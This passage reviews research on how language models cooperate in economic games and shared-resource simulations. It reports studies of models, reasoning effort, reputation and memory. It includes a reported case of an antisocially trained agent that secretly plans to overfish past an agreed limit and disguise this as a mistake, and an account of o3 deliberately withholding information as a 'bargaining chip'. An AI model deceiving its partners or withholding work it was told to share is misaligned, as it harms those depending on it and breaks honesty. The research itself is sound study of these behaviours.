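Li and Shirado compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers in games played only once. The table shows in how many of 100 trials each model cooperated, and the average share it gave away in the dictator game. Each cell lists the ordinary model's figure first, then the reasoning model's.

| Models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game gift |
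|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 | 41% / 32% |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts, while Anthropic's cooperated about as much. The Anthropic comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses one model with reasoning switched off or on, whereas o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training.

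DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only three of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, even though it had no special training in reasoning. Yet it gave away almost half its money in the dictator game, so it seems to put some weight on a stranger's payoff. Perhaps it follows a separate custom for each game, splitting money evenly in the dictator game and giving the textbook answer, defection, in the prisoner's dilemma.

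Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with 15. They compare this with the claim that people become greedier when they deliberate, though the evidence for that claim is weak. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Reasoning may therefore have lowered cooperation partly by giving the model a goal it did not have when it answered immediately.

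In groups of four that played ten rounds, o1, the more able reasoner, earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed. But it earned less than it would have in a cooperative group. Four copies of o1 averaged only 740 points each, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap between older and reasoning models in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, which it could keep or contribute to a pool that grew by 60%. The copies could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

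Within a single model, however, more reasoning went with larger contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

At high effort, most choices were either very generous or very mean, so the average is not typical of them. Payoffs also fell as contributions rose. If nobody contributed or punished, each player would get 40 tokens, including 20 that players receive for rewards and punishments. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so average contributions of 12.6 should have raised the average payoff to about 47.5. The players ended with 37.0 because punishment destroyed about 10.5. A player who punishes spends one token to take three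 from someone else, so the group loses four. More reasoning made o3-mini give more on average, but it also left the group poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Twenty-five models and seven developers

In April 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reported a much larger comparison, of 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation. Others measured strategic skill, such as bidding in auctions or guessing what other players will guess.

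The models had fairly similar scores for skill but differed widely in cooperation. The standard deviation across models was 6% of the average for coordination with a partner and 11% for depth of strategic reasoning, but about 50% for cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. This is good evidence that strategic skill does not determine how cooperative a model is.

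Cooperation also showed no consistent trend across successive models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5). Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). Capability presumably increased in both series, so it can't explain both trends. The newest models in the study broke both trends. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and cooperation fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

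Switching on reasoning made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. The collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado saw with reasoning in Gemini 2.0 therefore did not recur in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does, but offers no formal test. Grouping the 25 published rates by developer accounts for about 40% of their variance, though random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Splitting the models into the nine that Affonso treated as frontier models and the 16 others, most of them smaller and cheaper, accounts for 36%, compared with 4% for a random split. On these figures, the larger models' greater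 cooperation is at least as clear as the differences between developers.

But the frontier models played only against fixed programs, while the others also played one another, and some of those almost never cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its partners' cooperative moves and after 4.5% of their defections. For Haiku, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. Opus's partners had just cooperated in 72% of rounds and Haiku's in 50%. At these rates, if Opus's partners had cooperated as often as Haiku's, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment overcorrects, because a cooperative player also draws more cooperation from its partners. Size still seems to matter among models that faced the same opponents. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano (38.5% against 15.1%), and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5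 Nano (6.3% against 1.5%).

Differences between developers might come from how they train their models after the first stage of text prediction. *Social Priors* (2026) changed training directly. It replaced one of the agents in a shared fishery with a version trained to be prosocial or antisocial. The prosocial version caught about as much as its neighbours, and the antisocial one caught more as the lake emptied. In one run the antisocial agent agreed to a limit of 10 tons but privately planned to take 12 because that would look like a mistake. It then gave an apology that would have scored well on a test of warm manner.

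Models can also develop a tendency to cooperate before they are trained to follow instructions. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites work in which Llama-3-8B had a stronger tendency to cooperate before this training than after it. That model's generosity may have come from the text it learned to predict. The result counts against Li and Shirado's suggestion that human feedback makes chatbots generous, though it covers only one model and one game.

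### Cooperation in the last round

Play in the last round, when a partner's goodwill is no longer worth anything, helps to tell instrumental cooperation from the unconditional kind. Affonso compared models on this in cooperation games that lasted ten rounds:

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 32% |
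| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 2% |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. In the last round, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behaved as a purely self-interested player would, although both had cooperated in about half of the earlier rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation depended on its partner but not on a future reward. Opus almost always repeated its partner's previous move, so much of its last-round cooperation could come from a habit of copying rather than concern for the partner's points. Affonso notes that Opus mentions fairness in its written reasoning even in the last round, but also that it may not tend to work backwards from the end of the game.

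*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand such games by adding a *harmony game*, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. Older models such as GPT-4o cooperated in it only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were matching their partners instead of comparing payoffs. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. Much of the early research used older models like these, so some of the models' choices in other games may also reflect confusion.

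The three newer models had almost the same average cooperation over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, between 52% and 57%, but they behaved differently in the last round with a generous partner. Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had heard that the partner was cooperative, but did so less reliably if the partner had a bad reputation.

### When helping is free

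In a prisoner's dilemma, a caring agent may still defect because it expects its partner to. Yadav and colleagues removed this reason to defect by letting agents help without losing anything. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each needed four pieces to complete a task. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

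A group can fail at this because its members won't answer requests or because they don't make the right ones. To separate willingness from ability, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one version a program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. In the other, the program asked for everything each agent needed, and the agents had to decide whether to help. Scores are percentages of what a perfect group would complete:

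| Model | Nothing automated | Others' help automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the cross-over that neuropsychologists require for a double dissociation. When help arrived automatically, o3 far outperformed Flash, but it did far worse than Flash when the agents had to provide the help themselves.

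The notes o3 wrote before acting suggest that it withheld information on purpose. In 39.3% of them, it wrote about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, and it called one piece of data a "great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did this. Such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause, but o3's response to payment also suggests that it withheld deliberately. When the researchers paid $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's groups completed 100 tasks instead of 34.

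This reverses the test proposed at the start for a prosocial disposition, and o3 helped much more once it gained something by helping. But explicit instructions (ask, send when asked, submit at once) also raised the total, to 63 tasks, without any payment, so part of the failure came from how o3 understood its instructions.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain as unwillingness to cooperate. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of requests, more than any other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. When requests were automatic, its reply rate fell to 76.5%. The share of its own completed tasks that it submitted also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%, which selfishness would not explain.

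These lapses compound, so if each of four pieces arrives with a probability of 0.765, all four arrive 34% of the time. An agent that submits 61% of the tasks with all four pieces then completes about 21% of all tasks. This is close to the 17.2% that o3-mini achieved, although the real game also allows late pieces to arrive. The most likely explanation is that the number of automatic requests overwhelmed o3-mini. The requests may also have contributed to o3's low score, because o3 submitted every finished task when it had no requests to answer but only 43% when it did. Automating requests therefore tests whether an agent can handle many requests as well as whether it is willing to help.

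Yadav and colleagues report almost no relation between capability and the number of tasks completed (a correlation of 0.16). With only eight models, however, the true correlation could be strong in either direction, from about −0.6 to 0.8. When nothing is automated, the task total also reflects both willingness to help and skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped readily, but its total was low because it was bad at asking. The individual cases are better evidence than the correlation, since o3 was more capable than several models that helped far more.

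### Reputation and memory

Among people, reputation supports cooperation between strangers. De Melo and colleagues told models that a questionnaire had identified their partner as cooperative or competitive. The three newer models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. The partner's actual conduct mattered much more. The same models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a program that rewarded cooperation and forgave lapses, and in 18% with one designed to exploit them.

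The older models had also cooperated more when pictures of the partner's face showed joy at mutual cooperation, but on average the newer ones did not. De Melo and colleagues think the newer models still process the faces but rely on them only when the other evidence conflicts. A change in training or size could also explain the difference, since the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways besides reasoning.

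*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those known to have helped others. In its setup, agents spread reputations through gossip. Downes and colleagues report that reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models did. These incentives favour cooperation, so better reasoning can make a self-interested agent more helpful, as it did among the students Proto and colleagues studied.

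More memory can reduce cooperation, even though reputation depends on memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that another would follow. They told the models to maximise their long-run earnings and varied how many past rounds each was shown, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a longer record led to less cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown 80.

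Old defections seem to cause the decline in cooperation. A single defection soon drops out of a two-round record, but it stays in an 80-round record along with all the retaliation that followed. When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an equally long one full of cooperation, the models became much more cooperative again. Removing the written reasoning also often made the decline smaller.

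The agents that defected were no better at serving their own interests. In a trust game, Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of rounds when given a record of two rounds and in 9.5% when given a record of 80, and its earnings fell by 40%. Lower cooperation came from pursuing self-interest poorly rather than more strongly, as it did among the low scorers in Proto and colleagues' experiment.

Liu and colleagues then trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long term. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. Its performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming stayed about the same. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may also have learned simply to cooperate.

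### The newest models

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in new versions of the Cleanup and Harvest games that Hughes and colleagues used. Each game draws its hidden rules from more than 50 million possible sets, so a model can't have read the solution. Agents had to experiment to find out which tools clean the river, or which apples are valuable and grow back quickly. Five copies of a model played the same map five times. They couldn't talk to each other, but they kept notes between attempts.

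Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games, so greater ability raised earnings, but cooperation did not improve to match. In the river game, fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river. In the orchard game, every team eventually ate all the apples, which stopped them from growing back, even though the strongest model described the dilemma in its notes. When different models played together, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not save the orchard.

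These results come from only three maps per game. An empty orchard also doesn't prove that the agents were greedy, because apples left on the trees at the end of an attempt are worth nothing to anyone, and agents that can't talk may underestimate how much the others will take. But the experiment shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, earn more than other models and recognise a dilemma, and still fail to sustain a shared resource.

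Other recent models cooperate when it helps nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 to a shared pool. Players never got their contributions back. If they missed the target, a disaster destroyed everyone's remaining money with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 units at a 10% risk and 4 at 90%. A group that wants the most money should therefore contribute only when the risk is above 50%.

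Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero, which destroyed money. Neither care for others nor self-interest can explain paying at zero risk. Ignorance of the payoffs can't explain it either, since several models correctly identified which option would earn more and then did not choose it. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. The other models seem to follow a rule of paying a fair share, whatever it achieves, so such payments should not be counted as evidence of a prosocial disposition.

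Cooperative models may also lose out when people choose agents by their earnings. Within any one group in Huynh and colleagues' study, members who contribute less always end with more on average, unless a disaster is certain. When the researchers simulated agents copying whichever model earned more, a population of six came to favour the smallest contributor, but a population of 30 favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite effect of size when the groups themselves grow, with selfish strategies taking over in groups of 64 and cooperative ones often surviving in groups of four. A developer whose customers reward high earnings could therefore unintentionally end up with selfish agents, even if the underlying models became no more capable.

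### What a choice in a game can reveal

Most of these experiments leave the purpose of the game unstated, so the model has to guess it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal, and Huynh and colleagues' basic instructions gave a target for the group but no goal for the individual player. A model that has learned to solve problems with one right answer may assume it should maximise its own points, as GPT-4o apparently did when it wrote its own steps. Another may assume it should play fair. Their choices would then differ because they interpreted the question differently, and the difference would not show that one cares more about the other player.

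Huynh and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions. Replacing words such as "disaster" with plain ones made no difference, but telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' payments at zero risk. The models' generosity was therefore partly a default that one sentence could override. Defaults still matter because users often don't state their aims either. Yadav and colleagues' game is easier to interpret because its instructions included a goal, which some models failed to pursue.

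Language models have also been trained on text about these games. Textbooks cover the prisoner's dilemma at length, and the term "tit for tat" appeared in the newer models' explanations of their choices in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. Affonso used neutral labels such as "Option J", which hide the name of the game but not its familiar payoffs. A model can therefore reproduce what its training text says about how people play, or how theorists say they should. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) shows that this imitation can be partial. In the first round of a public goods game, eight of 11 models contributed amounts close to those people gave. By the last round none did, because people usually give less as the game goes on, while seven of the models gave more.

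Downes and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a language model is a predictor and not a party to the game, because it has never had anything at stake. Cooperation is only a problem for agents whose interests can conflict, and on their view a model can describe or act out that problem without facing it. If they are right, a model that keeps its points is only acting out self-interest.

Downes and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this. Agents drew supplies from a store they were told they shared, and in one version an agent that ran out of reserves was removed from the game. Thirteen of 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents ran out because they took too little, although taking more would have harmed nobody. But the researchers acknowledge that the game contained no real dilemma, since every agent always received what it asked for. The agents had reason to believe that restraint helped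 the others, so an agent that cared about them might also have taken too little.

In the version without reserves, Claude took 17.7 units more than usual in the last period, although it cooperated in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cared about others might reasonably behave differently in the two cases, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma takes points from the partner, while supplies left in the store after the final period are no use to anyone.

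The objection about stakes matters less for practical purposes than for psychology, because an agent that withholds information from its colleagues does the same damage whether or not it wants anything. In practice, we need to know whether choices in games predict choices in real work, and Affonso's study leaves this open. The office in Yadav and colleagues' study is more like real work than a prisoner's dilemma is, but its tasks are still invented.

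Real agents also usually act for someone. A purchasing agent that gives half of its client's money to a seller isn't being generous, because the money isn't its own. If it bargains hard, it may be loyally serving the client rather than itself. In most of these games, the experimenters didn't tell the model whose money it was playing with. Experimenters could give the same model the same choice twice, once with its own points and once with a client's, and then let it help a third party without any loss to the client. A model that bargained hard only for the client and helped the third party would have looked selfish in an ordinary game.
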